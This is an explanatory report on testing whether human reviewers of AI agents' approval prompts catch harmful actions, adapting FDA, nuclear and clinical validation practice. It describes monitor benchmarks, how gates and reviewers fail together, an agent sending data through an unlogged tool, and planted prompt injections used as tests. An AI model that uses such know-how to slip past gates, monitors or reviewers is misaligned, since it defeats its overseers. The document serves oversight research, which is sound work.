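Medical devices and nuclear control rooms also depend on people to use them correctly under pressure, and regulators expect tests of the person and the equipment together. Researchers in clinical AI and drug development are working out similar rules for software. People in each field have to decide what counts as a pass, who judges it, and what happens when the design changes.

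### Medical devices

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers start by listing the critical tasks, where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. The FDA puts more weight on how severe the harm would be than on how likely it is, because the frequency of mistakes is very hard to estimate and many only become apparent when somebody watches people use the device.

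Manufacturers then run two kinds of test. Formative evaluations take place during design. They can be small and informal, using mock-ups and company employees, and participants may think aloud as they work. The final validation test is stricter. Participants must represent the real users and perform every critical task with the final interface in realistic conditions. They don't think aloud, because users wouldn't. They get the same training as real users, if any, and then wait from an hour to several days before the test, because people forget what they learned.

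IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, has the same two parts and calls the second one summative evaluation. The standard bases this evaluation on hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of use that could lead to harm. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026, partly to match the standard's terms. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's core expectations for validation did not change.

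Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples resemble the problem of approval prompts. In one, a user who means to pause an alarm switches it off permanently. A possible fix is a confirmation step, and the FDA lists a validation test as the way to find out whether it works. In the other, a user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. The first fix the FDA lists is to reduce the false alarms.

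The FDA also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, then protective measures such as interlocks and warning screens, then instructions and training. Taking away an agent's permission to delete email would belong in the first group. An approval prompt resembles a warning screen, so it belongs in the second group at best. If test participants make serious errors and the manufacturer proposes more training, it must supply data showing that the training works.

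#### Why 15 people?

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same device would count as two groups, because they differ in knowledge and may do different tasks.

The number comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the results and checked what share of the known problems each sample would have found:

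| Participants | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Beyond 15 people, each extra participant reveals few new problems. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum but doesn't claim it is statistically correct, since the chance of meeting a problem varies with the user, the device and the problem. The percentages also cover only known problems in one piece of software, so they leave out any problem that none of the 60 people ran into.

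Fifteen people are still too few to show that a fault is rare. Even if all 15 do a task correctly, up to about 18% of users might fail at it, by the calculation used earlier for rare failures.

#### What counts as a pass

The FDA sets no maximum error rate, because the test is meant to find which part of the interface causes errors and why. In another of its hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The manufacturer learns from interviews that the options on the screen confused these three and two other participants, who avoided the error. It redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the retest.

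A device passes if changing its interface could not eliminate or reduce any remaining serious use errors. If serious use errors remain, the manufacturer has to show that further improvement is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. For example, some people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe even though they have read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept that risk, since another redesign probably wouldn't change the habit.

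The same argument would be less convincing if the developer of an approval prompt made it about people who click "approve" out of habit, because the developer can often add an execution gate or reduce the agent's permissions.

Manufacturers may also discount an error if the test conditions caused it. Anthropic's testers, for instance, had nothing of their own to lose by approving a dangerous command. But the FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test was too unrealistic and the manufacturer should repeat it in better conditions.

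#### What happens after a change

When a manufacturer changes a device, it has to work out which critical tasks the change affects and may need to test those again. A separate question is how much evidence it must send to the FDA. At a July 2026 briefing on its new guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff described three levels:

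- **Category 1:** The change doesn't affect how people use the device. A company that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions, and leaves the screen alone, sends only a short statement and summary.
- **Category 2:** The change affects use, but the company can justify not submitting a new validation test. One example is an implanted drug pump with a larger reservoir, where doctors still program the pump in the same way.
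- **Category 3:** The company submits a new validation test. Replacing the pump programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen falls into this category, because it affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors.

These categories determine only what the company submits. They don't lower the standard of testing, and the company still has to validate design changes under separate quality rules. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) advises companies to be ready to share test results even when they think they don't have to submit them, because FDA reviewers usually expect to see them.

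The first example would be a poor model for AI agents, because an update can change the mistakes reviewers have to catch without changing the approval prompt.

### Nuclear control rooms

In the United States, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review control rooms using NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). They apply it to new plants and to changes in the licences of existing ones. The review covers the whole design process, from analysing operators' tasks to monitoring their performance once the plant is running.

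The main test of people and equipment together is integrated system validation. Crews of real operators handle normal operation, equipment failures and accidents on a full-scale simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. Evaluators record whether the plant stays within safe limits, whether the crew completes the necessary tasks, how well its members understand the situation, and how heavy their workload is.

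The evaluators set acceptance criteria before the test. Some measures decide whether the design passes, such as whether the crew starts emergency cooling within the time the safety analysis allows. Others mainly help explain a failure, but they can also reveal problems when the crew meets the main criterion. For example, a crew might act in time but misunderstand the state of the plant for several minutes, which could point to a fault in a display.

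Control-room testing resembles agent oversight more closely than most device testing does. The FDA's definition of a use error excludes results caused solely by device failure, and many of its examples involve people operating a working device incorrectly. In a control-room test, evaluators deliberately make the equipment fail and check whether the crew notices, understands and responds in time. A reviewer facing the invoice request has a similar job, because the agent has already gone wrong before the prompt appears.

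These tests are small as well, since a plant has only a handful of crews. If five crews all handle a scenario correctly, up to about 45% of similar crews might still fail. But the plant has other protections. Operators train repeatedly on simulators and follow written procedures, and automatic systems serve as execution gates, shutting the reactor down if certain limits are crossed, whatever the crew does.

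A final test on a full simulator also comes late, when changes to the design are expensive. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has therefore developed the idea of validating a design in stages. Designers might test one display with a few operators, then a group of systems on a partial simulator, and finally the whole control room. The case for the design then rests on evidence from every stage rather than on a single test. But an early result supports the final case only to the extent that the version tested resembles the finished one.

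### Clinical AI and drug trials

A medical AI system can do well on stored scans and still help doctors little, since they may misread its output, ignore it or trust it too much. DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use such a system while caring for real patients. These studies come after offline tests on existing data, and often after a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. They come before large randomised trials, which compare patients treated with and without the system.

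DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline that lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones for researchers to describe, but it sets no pass mark. Researchers report who the users were and how they were trained, how often users disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, how easy the system was to use, and any changes made to it during the study. Changes are acceptable at this stage because one aim is to find problems before a large trial, where changing the system midway would make the result hard to interpret.

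Early live studies can reveal how a system fails in a real clinic, but they are usually too small to show that patients do better. The equivalent for agent oversight would be a study that closely monitors a few people using an approval prompt in their own work. It could reveal, for example, that they approve requests while on the phone, but it would contain too few harmful requests to measure how often they stop them.

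Drug developers have used stages like these for much longer. In phase 1, they study a drug's safety and dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and in phase 3 they test the drug in hundreds or thousands, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Monitoring continues after approval because a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 rarely appears in a trial. The phases work partly because the drug stays the same throughout, whereas an agent's model may be replaced several times during a single phase.

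### Validating the human reviewer as a control

The framework most directly concerned with agents, *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), comes from the pharmaceutical industry. It proposes a way to validate agents that help plan and run clinical trials. Most of its authors work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA. They drew on 113 documents, existing rules such as the EU AI Act, and interviews with 18 experts.

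In this framework, a company first scores the risk of the agent as if nobody were checking it:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers increase the score if an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. Outside medicine, a company can replace the last multiplier with one for other kinds of harm. The invoice agent might get an A of 8 for planning and carrying out its own steps, a multiplier of 1.5 because nobody can unsend the email, and 1.25 for each of the other two multipliers. Its score would be about 19, in the "high" band of 10 to 20.

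Adding an approval prompt doesn't change that score, because Burugupalli and colleagues score what the agent could do with its tools and passwords if its controls failed. A company therefore can't reduce A to 5 or 6 by arguing that an agent with a prompt only recommends actions. The prompt counts only later, when the company works out how much risk remains, and the company has to validate the prompt as part of the workflow.

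Burugupalli and colleagues consider human oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Sterz and colleagues proposed similar conditions, but Burugupalli and colleagues also stress where in the process the review takes place. If a reviewer sees only a final ranking of hospitals for a trial, they may not be able to tell that the agent left out the hospitals' current capacity. If the reviewer approves a plan too early, they have little control over what the agent does next. A test therefore has to establish whether the reviewer can still see each kind of failure, and do something about it, when the request reaches them.

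The company sets its acceptance criteria before testing. Its quality and governance staff approve the testing strategy and any remaining risk. Material changes to the model, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use can require another validation. This rule suits agents much better than one that depends mainly on whether the screen has changed.

But VITAL is itself a proposal. The multipliers are illustrative, and a different plausible set moved three of the four example systems down a risk category. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to evaluate the framework over 12 to 18 months on three to five agents. The researchers call for tests of human review, but the tests they describe for their four examples mostly check the agent. None checks whether the person approving the work catches a deliberately planted fault, so a company could follow the examples closely and still not know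 how good its reviewers are.

### Can these methods work for AI agents?

The fields differ in how demanding and how independent their checks are:

| Field | What counts as a pass | Who judges | After a design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | No serious use errors that a better design could reduce, and benefits that outweigh the remaining risk | The manufacturer, then the FDA for devices it reviews | Test the affected critical tasks again if the risk analysis calls for it |
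| Nuclear control rooms | Crews meet criteria set beforehand | The plant's owner or designer, then the regulator | Review the change, and repeat the validation if it is significant |
| Early clinical AI studies | No fixed standard; the results inform the decision to run a larger trial | Researchers, ethics committees and journal reviewers | Report what changed and when |
| Drug trials | Benefit on an outcome chosen beforehand, with acceptable side effects | The drug regulator | Run new studies if the change could alter the drug's effects |
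| Pharmaceutical agents under VITAL | Criteria the company sets beforehand | The company's quality and governance staff | Validate again after a material change |

Agents change more often than any of these except the last, so a full validation for every update would soon become impractical. With three groups of users and monthly updates, the FDA's minimum of 15 people per group would mean 540 test sessions a year. Developers could limit this by testing only the tasks that a change affects, as the FDA allows, but that is harder for a model than for a touchscreen because a new model could affect any request the agent makes. They would first have to find out how the agent's mistakes have changed. They can do much of that without human participants, by running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

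A manufacturer can list the critical tasks for an infusion pump, but nobody can list everything a browser agent might ask to do. Nuclear evaluators can't test every accident either, so they select a range of conditions that the plant might face. Agent developers could similarly select kinds of harm to test, such as sending confidential data or making an unauthorised payment. Their selection would be less reliable, because a power plant has known equipment and written procedures, while an agent may open any website. Some of those websites may contain prompt injections from attackers who look for untested cases.

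Users' lack of training seems a less serious objection, at least for device testing. The FDA has rules for devices that patients use at home, and it expects manufacturers to test them on ordinary people with no more training than real users would get. By that standard, a test of a consumer agent on employees of a technology company would count as formative, however well the researchers ran it. The nuclear comparison is much weaker here, because control-room operators are licensed, practise together and can't switch off the reactor's protection system when they find it inconvenient.

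The approval prompts studied so far would also struggle to pass a test like the FDA's. People using the ledger approved 24% of unsafe requests, the lowest rate of the four interfaces in that study. If 15 people each faced one unsafe request, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one would approve it. If that mistake could cause serious harm, the developer would have to redesign the prompt or explain why no practical change could reduce the risk further.

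## How should testing move from the laboratory to the field?

Testing should begin where a failure can't hurt anyone and move towards real work only as the evidence for an interface improves. The six stages in this table draw on the agent studies and on practice in fields such as medical devices. They are not an established standard, and a developer could merge some or repeat others.

| Stage | Question | Participants and tasks | Main measures |
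|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis and bench tests | Does the evidence reach the screen, and does a refusal take effect? | No reviewers; the software handles harmful and harmless cases | Harmful cases shown correctly, false alarms, refusals that work |
| 2. Formative work | Do people understand what they see? | About 5 to 20 likely users try mock-ups or a simulated agent | Misreadings and the reasons for them |
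| 3. Controlled experiment | Do people decide better than they would with another interface? | Often several hundred people judge requests, some with seeded errors | Unsafe approval rate, false refusal rate |
| 4. Realistic simulation | Does the benefit last through long sessions with rare faults? | Real overseers work for days in a copy of their own systems | The same two rates under working conditions |
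| 5. Limited field pilot | Does it work in people's own jobs? | A small group does real work, with other protections left on | Seeded requests approved, misses found later, prompts switched off |
| 6. Monitoring after release | Does it go on working? | All users do their ordinary work | Changes in the pilot's measures, incidents |

The invoice case can go through all six stages. Suppose an accounting firm is building a "history prompt", which tells the reviewer where the contents of an attachment came from. The firm decides at the start that the prompt passes only if staff approve no more than 10% of requests that would send raw invoice rows to an outsider. This limit and the firm's other pass marks are invented for illustration.

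### Bench tests of the display

In a hazard analysis, the developer lists the harms the agent could do and works out what a reviewer would have to see to recognise each one. The accounting firm's list might include raw rows on the second sheet of a spreadsheet, a chart that reveals individual invoices, and a correct file addressed to the wrong auditor. The firm doesn't need to rely on a reviewer to catch any of these that an execution gate can reliably block.

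A bench test can then check, without recruiting participants, whether the evidence reaches the screen and whether a refusal stops the action.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, provide an example of the first kind of test. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests "monitors", which are language models that search a coding agent's work for decisions the user ought to check. An oversight interface could use such a monitor to choose what to show. The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases:

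- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted several requirements from a task document. The monitor has to notice that the code settles questions the document leaves open.
- **SilentSwap:** They changed five behaviours in a program so that it no longer matched its document, although its existing tests still passed. The monitor has to find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and cut each record off just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision the user was about to object to.

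FeedbackTrace is the closest to ordinary oversight. Given the plain record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sorting the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses raised the range to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the plain records to 42% on the longest third. Sun and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the scores may understate what they can do.

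In the main test, the monitor is told that every case contains something to find. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 FeedbackTrace cases that deserved the user's attention with 50 that didn't. With the plain record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the cases that deserved attention and 88% of those that didn't, a d′ of about 0.1. An interface built on this monitor would warn people about nearly everything. GLM-5.3 did better with the sorted record, flagging 54% of the cases that deserved attention and 16% of the others (a d′ of about 1.1), but it still missed almost half the cases that mattered.

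Sun and colleagues also traced why three of the monitors failed when they used the sorted record. In FeedbackTrace, the models' input always contained the necessary evidence, so they had misjudged it, and showing them more of the record wouldn't fix that. But user objections are an imperfect marker of bad decisions, because users don't object to mistakes they never notice. The benchmark also has no human reviewers, so a good score would establish only that a prompt could show people the right thing.

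For the history prompt, the firm runs 300 harmful requests that hide raw rows in ten ways, along with 300 harmless ones. The prompt passes if it reveals the rows in at least 297 of the harmful requests and wrongly reports them in no more than 6 of the harmless ones. The first threshold is strict because even a careful reviewer would probably approve a harmful request that looks harmless. The firm also refuses 300 requests and revises the design if even one email is sent anyway.

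### Mock-ups and a researcher playing the agent

Formative work can begin before the agent exists. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study that researchers, most of them at Apple, ran with 20 employees of a large technology company. Participants typed commands into a chat window, watched what they took to be an agent using a website, and could press a button to interrupt it. A researcher in another room controlled the mouse and keyboard.

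Some participants looked for a holiday home on Airbnb's site and others shopped on Apple's. The script included an ambiguous request (several places are called Springfield), a task that went smoothly, and two kinds of failure. In one, the agent got stuck in a loop because the option the user wanted wasn't available. In the other, it carried on normally but picked the wrong dates or warranty. The script also included a risky step, either paying for the booking or opening a chat with customer service.

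Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent got stuck or made a mistake. But one said the button was "definitely not enough" for a user who wasn't watching, and participants generally agreed that they wouldn't watch everything in real life. They wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One wanted it to log in, add the payment method and stay silent until the final click. A developer could use these comments to design tests, such as comparing a single confirmation before payment with a confirmation at every page.

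These are preferences, and Cheng and colleagues avoid using them to recommend particular designs. All the participants worked for the same company, had some prior exposure to agents, and may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. A person playing an agent also can't reproduce a real model's delays and odd mistakes.

Formative work can also expose an impossible workload. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They then discussed what would help and built paper mock-ups. A company that learned this from a workshop could change the job before paying for software.

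Participants' behaviour in these sessions can also suggest what to measure next. Dissanayake and colleagues began with a formative study of 12 people, who accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and recognised this only afterwards. The researchers then designed their 36-person experiment to examine the problem systematically.

The accounting firm tests its prompt on two groups of six accounts staff and rewrites it after the first. It goes ahead if everyone in the second group can explain, without help, where the rows came from and what the Approve button will do. If one person approves the raw rows because they misread the prompt, the firm rewrites it again, since the wording is still easy to change.

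### The controlled experiment

The experiment compares the new interface with a control that shows the same evidence, so that the result reflects how the facts are arranged. Its seeded errors must be real faults that aren't obvious. SilentSwap offers a good method for software tasks. For each of the five changes seeded in a program, Sun and colleagues wrote a test that had to pass with none of the changes present, fail with only that change, pass with only the other four, and fail with all five. This established that each fault was real and separate from the others. The program's existing tests still passed, so they didn't reveal the faults.

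Seeded errors are fairly easy to keep harmless here. Tang and colleagues used sample websites and gave participants fictional personal details, so a wrong click couldn't expose anyone's data.

To pass, the history prompt has to do better than the full log, and participants must approve no more than 3% of unsafe requests. This is stricter than the firm's 10% limit because people may become less inclined to refuse when bad requests are rare. In the visual-search figures given earlier, the criterion c rose by about 0.55 when targets became rarer. If sensitivity stays the same, the z value of the hit rate falls by that amount:

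z(96.6%) − 0.55 ≈ 1.83 − 0.55 = 1.28 ≈ z(90%)

Reviewers who approve 3.4% of unsafe requests in the experiment might approve 10% in ordinary work. The firm also requires an interval that rules out more than five extra false refusals per 100 legitimate requests.

The ledger, at 24%, would fail badly. The firm could then revise the wording, or it could stop the agent from emailing any file made from raw invoices and have a person attach the totals.

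If an interface makes people more confident in wrong answers, that can also be a reason to stop and redesign it. The trace-review interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had this effect, so by that standard it should be redesigned.

### Long sessions with rare faults

Dhanorkar and Passi argue that oversight research is disconnected from practice because most of it is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. A simulation can narrow this gap before mistakes have real consequences. In the simulation, people who do the job work through ordinary requests in a copy of their own systems, with the usual interruptions.

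Test sessions need to be long because attention can fade quickly. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

This stage is expensive because faults are rare, so the test needs many participants. Suppose 60 accounts staff each handle 40 requests a day for a five-day week, and one request in 100 would send out raw rows. Each person sees only two bad requests, and the group sees 120. The history prompt passes if they approve no more than 12 of them. To be 95% confident that the true approval rate for bad requests was below 10%, the firm could accept only about five approvals. A vendor could split the cost among several client firms by recruiting staff from each.

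If staff did well in the experiment but badly in the field, better wording probably won't help. The firm should first try reducing the workload, for example by having the agent ask only about files that leave the company.

### A pilot with the other protections left on

In the pilot, people use the interface for real work, with a second check meant to stop wrong approvals from causing harm. At the accounting firm, a gate holds every outgoing attachment until a second person releases it. The system records the reviewer's decision before the gate acts, so the firm can tell which mistakes the reviewer caught. However, staff who know about the second check may take less care with the first.

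Thirty staff use the history prompt for 12 weeks. At 40 requests each per working day, that is 72,000 requests. The firm goes ahead if they meet the 10% limit, refuse no more than 2% of legitimate requests, and leave the prompt switched on in at least 95% of sessions. If people keep switching it off, the firm returns the design to formative work to find out what annoys them. If any raw rows reach an outsider, the firm stops the pilot immediately.

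Measuring the 10% is the difficult part. Researchers in the laboratory know which requests are bad, but nobody at work does, and most bad requests that staff approve will look like any other approval. Four methods can help, though each can give misleading results.

#### Seeded requests

A company can insert harmless fake requests into ordinary work and count how many of them people approve. The best-known precedent is threat image projection in airport security, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described its introduction in the United States, where the system would store each screener's responses for officials to collect every three months.

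When screeners suspect an item, they press a button and learn at once whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the bag again without the fake item. Otherwise, somebody inspects the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared screeners' scores on projected items with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The projection data covered 1.2 million items seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore reflect real detection but overstate it, since screeners caught 79% of items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones.

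Unrealistic fakes may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images. The results suggest that about a third of the airport's images contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when the item was in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts could score well without getting better at finding weapons. In Britain, a contractor, QinetiQ, reviews these images for the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

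Reviewers could also recognize a fake request from an AI agent, perhaps because the file name is unfamiliar or the request arrives when the agent has nothing to send. The firm can make this less likely by copying a genuine request and changing only the attachment. It also needs many different fake requests and has to replace them. At the European airport, the average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

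Seeds also reveal little about any one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projected items per screener. Their data fit the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

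If the firm seeds one request in 200, its 30 staff see 360 seeds, or 12 each. With k = 12/93 and r₁ = 0.7, the reliability of one person's score is about 0.23, assuming that reviewers differ from one another as much as those screeners did. More than three quarters of the variation between their scores would then be due to chance. The 360 seeds together are still useful for estimating the group's rate, and the prompt passes if staff approve no more than 36 of them.

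Seeded test requests change the behaviour they measure, because they make bad requests more common and remind staff to look for them. Airports want this effect, but a company that uses seeds during the pilot and then stops has tested a different safeguard from the one it releases. It could fairly claim only that staff meet the limit while one request in 200 is a test.

A displayed seed also tests only the person. To test the agent and the display as well, the firm needs an equivalent of the airport's covert tests. It could plant a vendor's note with hidden instructions in a test account and follow what happens.

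#### Staggered or randomised rollout

A company that gives everyone the new prompt on the same day can only compare the months before with the months after. If the agent's model improves in the same month, that improvement will look like an effect of the prompt. Suppose the accounting firm has 12 offices and draws lots to decide which three switch each month, until all have switched. It can then compare offices using the old prompt with offices using the new one in the same month, when they all use the same version of the agent.

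Drawing lots matters because volunteers are probably more careful than other staff. Even so, 12 offices are a small sample, however many requests they handle, because people in the same office share a manager and habits. Staff who move between offices or talk about the tests can make the difference between the groups harder to detect. If the new prompt irritates people so much that they email files themselves, harmful approvals may fall without any drop in leaks, so the firm has to count raw rows that leave by any route.

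#### Expert re-review

Seeds measure how people handle faults that somebody thought of in advance. Experts can look for other faults by rereading a random sample of what staff approved. Suppose staff approved 70,000 genuine requests, and experts reread 1,000 of them and find two harmful ones. The best estimate is 140 harmful approvals in total, but the 95% interval is about 17 to 500.

Sampling risky requests more heavily is more efficient. If 2,000 of the approvals sent an attachment outside the firm, experts might reread 500 of those and 500 of the other 68,000. Each harmful approval found in the first group then counts as 4 in the estimated total, and each one found in the second counts as 136, so finding even one in the second group would change the estimate a great deal.

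By rereading approvals, experts can count the harmful requests that staff missed. To get an unsafe approval rate, they also have to reread refusals and count the harmful requests that staff stopped. If staff missed 140 and stopped 260, the rate is 140 out of 400, or 35%. Rereading refusals also shows how often staff blocked legitimate work.

Experts also miss bad cases, especially when nearly everything they read is fine. The firm can measure how often by adding known bad cases to the ones they review. If they catch 80% of these, it can divide the 140 misses by 0.8 for a corrected estimate of 175. That correction fails if the record is incomplete, because an expert who can't see a file's history can miss the same problems the reviewer did. Experts who know that an approval led to a complaint may also judge it too harshly.

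#### Brief surveys during work

A short question after a few randomly chosen decisions can help explain the other results. "What was in the file you just sent?" is better than "Did you feel in control?" because the firm can check the answer. But people who expect a question may read more carefully. The firm can test for this by comparing how often staff approve seeded requests when they get the questions and when they don't. Busy people will also skip the question, so the answers may leave out the moments when oversight is weakest.

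### Test requests with real effects

A fake request to send confidential data becomes a real leak if somebody connects it to the mail system by mistake. The safest fake request changes only what the reviewer sees. Its Approve button runs no tool, and the software that creates it has no password for the mail server. This barrier is better than a record of successful trials because it still works when a trial goes wrong. Where a test needs the agent to act, the firm should use test accounts and addresses that it controls.

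Refusing a fake request can also have effects. The employee might then call the auditor, report a data breach or abandon the real job. If the refusal enters the agent's record, the agent may stop sending the legitimate totals. The firm can prevent most of this by keeping seeds out of the agent's record and telling the reviewer about the test as soon as they decide. The genuine request then has to return to the reviewer for a separate decision, as the real bag does at an airport.

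That notice carries its own risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them there was no test image. People reviewing AI agents' requests might instead assume that anything alarming is a test and not report a real attack. They should therefore report every suspicious request, and the system can tell them afterwards which ones were tests.

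### Consent, deception and surveillance

Laboratory studies of oversight often involve some deception, because people who know what the researchers have planted will look for it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, volunteers believed for one session that they were using an agent, and the researchers told them the truth at the end. A research ethics committee and the company's lawyers had approved its methods.

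At work, the tests can go on for months, and employees may not feel free to refuse. A company can tell them about the programme and still get useful results. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the airport was using projected images to monitor them. The accounting firm can likewise announce that fake requests will appear, explain what it records and who can see it, and keep only the timing secret. Staff should be able to opt out of the research without their managers finding out.

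A system that records every approval can easily become a way of ranking employees. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for individuals. With 12 seeds per person, reliability at the accounting firm would be about 0.23, so disciplining people for their scores would mostly punish them for bad luck. Discipline would also give staff a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which would spoil the measurement. An independent researcher could keep the names and give managers only group results.

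The records that experts reread include emails and invoices from suppliers and auditors who haven't agreed to this use. The firm should remove names where it can, limit who has access and delete the copies afterwards. Consumer products call for more caution, because a fake request to transfer someone's savings could cause distress. A company should send such requests only to customers who have explicitly signed up for them.

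### Monitoring after release

Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing before release can't cover every failure, so the seeds and expert re-reviews have to continue after release, with a rule for what to do when the results get worse.

The rule has to allow for chance variation in the measured rate. Suppose 300 staff now use the history prompt and see 1,200 seeds a month. If they truly approve 9% of them, the measured rate will still exceed 10% in about one month in nine, even if every decision is independent. A firm that withdrew the agent each time would probably do so at least once a year because of chance alone. It could instead act when the rate exceeds 10% for two months running, or 13% in any single month. It would then hold all outgoing attachments again, as in the pilot, until it found the cause.

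A new model should go through the bench tests before anyone uses it, because it can change the reviewers' job even if its overall accuracy is about the same as the old model's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the accounting firm, a similar change could add a third to the number of requests each person handles. The simulation would then no longer match the job, and the firm would have to repeat it at the new workload.

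The firm should also update its tests after real incidents. For example, if the agent puts raw rows into the body of an email, which the history prompt doesn't cover, the firm should add this to its hazard list, test whether the prompt can display it, and include it among the seeds.

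## What evidence should exist before a confirmation design is relied on?

An organisation that deploys an AI agent should rely on a confirmation step only as far as tests show that reviewers catch harmful requests the organisation's other protections miss. It needs more of this evidence when an action is hard to undo, and must gather some of it again when the agent or the job changes. European law will require effective human oversight of some AI systems from December 2027, but the standard meant to explain how to achieve it was still a draft in October 2026.

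### How much credit the reviewer deserves

Suppose an agent makes 100 unsafe proposals and an execution gate stops 90 of them. If reviewers catch 60% of the other 10, the deployer can credit them with preventing 6 harms, and 4 proposals get through. But the proposals the gate misses may also be harder for people to catch. If reviewers catch only 10% of them, the deployer can credit them with preventing 1 harm, and 9 proposals get through.

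As a formula, the number of harms that get through is:

N × g × h

Here N is the number of unsafe proposals, g is the share that the gate misses, and h is the share of those misses that reviewers approve. The deployer needs h, but an ordinary test of reviewers doesn't measure it. Suppose reviewers judge 100 unsafe proposals with the gate switched off and catch 60. They might have caught 54 of the 90 that the gate would stop and 6 of the 10 it would miss, or 59 of the 90 and 1 of the 10. The deployer who knows only that the gate misses 10% and reviewers miss 40% can conclude only that between 0 and 10 unsafe proposals would get through both.

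People and gates can fail together because they often depend on the same record. In the invoice case, suppose the agent moves the raw rows through a tool that the software doesn't log. The gate finds no raw rows in the file's history and lets the request through. The approval prompt then shows the reviewer the same clean history, so even a careful reviewer approves the request.

To measure h, a deployer can run unsafe cases through the gate until it has missed enough of them, then show those misses to reviewers among ordinary requests. Reviewers have to see exactly what the product would display, including any mistakes. If the gate misses 10% of unsafe cases, finding 60 misses takes about 600 cases, but running them through the gate needs no participants.

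The deployer should then plan around the low end of the confidence interval for the reviewers' refusal rate. If they refuse 36 of 60 such requests, the estimated rate is 60%. With a design effect of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so a cautious deployer would plan for nearly 6 of the 10 getting through instead of 4.

A good gate also makes the reviewer's job harder. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the gate stops 90% of those, only about one in 10,000 requests that reach the reviewer is unsafe. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, and they may assume the gate has already stopped anything serious. Improving the gate can lower the reviewers' catch rate further, because the remaining unsafe requests are probably the hardest to recognise.

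Giving the reviewer a separate source of evidence should help. A reviewer who opens report.csv and sees individual invoices doesn't depend on the software's description of where the file came from. This is a reason to put a preview of the attachment in the confirmation prompt, though a deployer would still have to test whether people look at it.

### What the ledger's gate did without a reviewer

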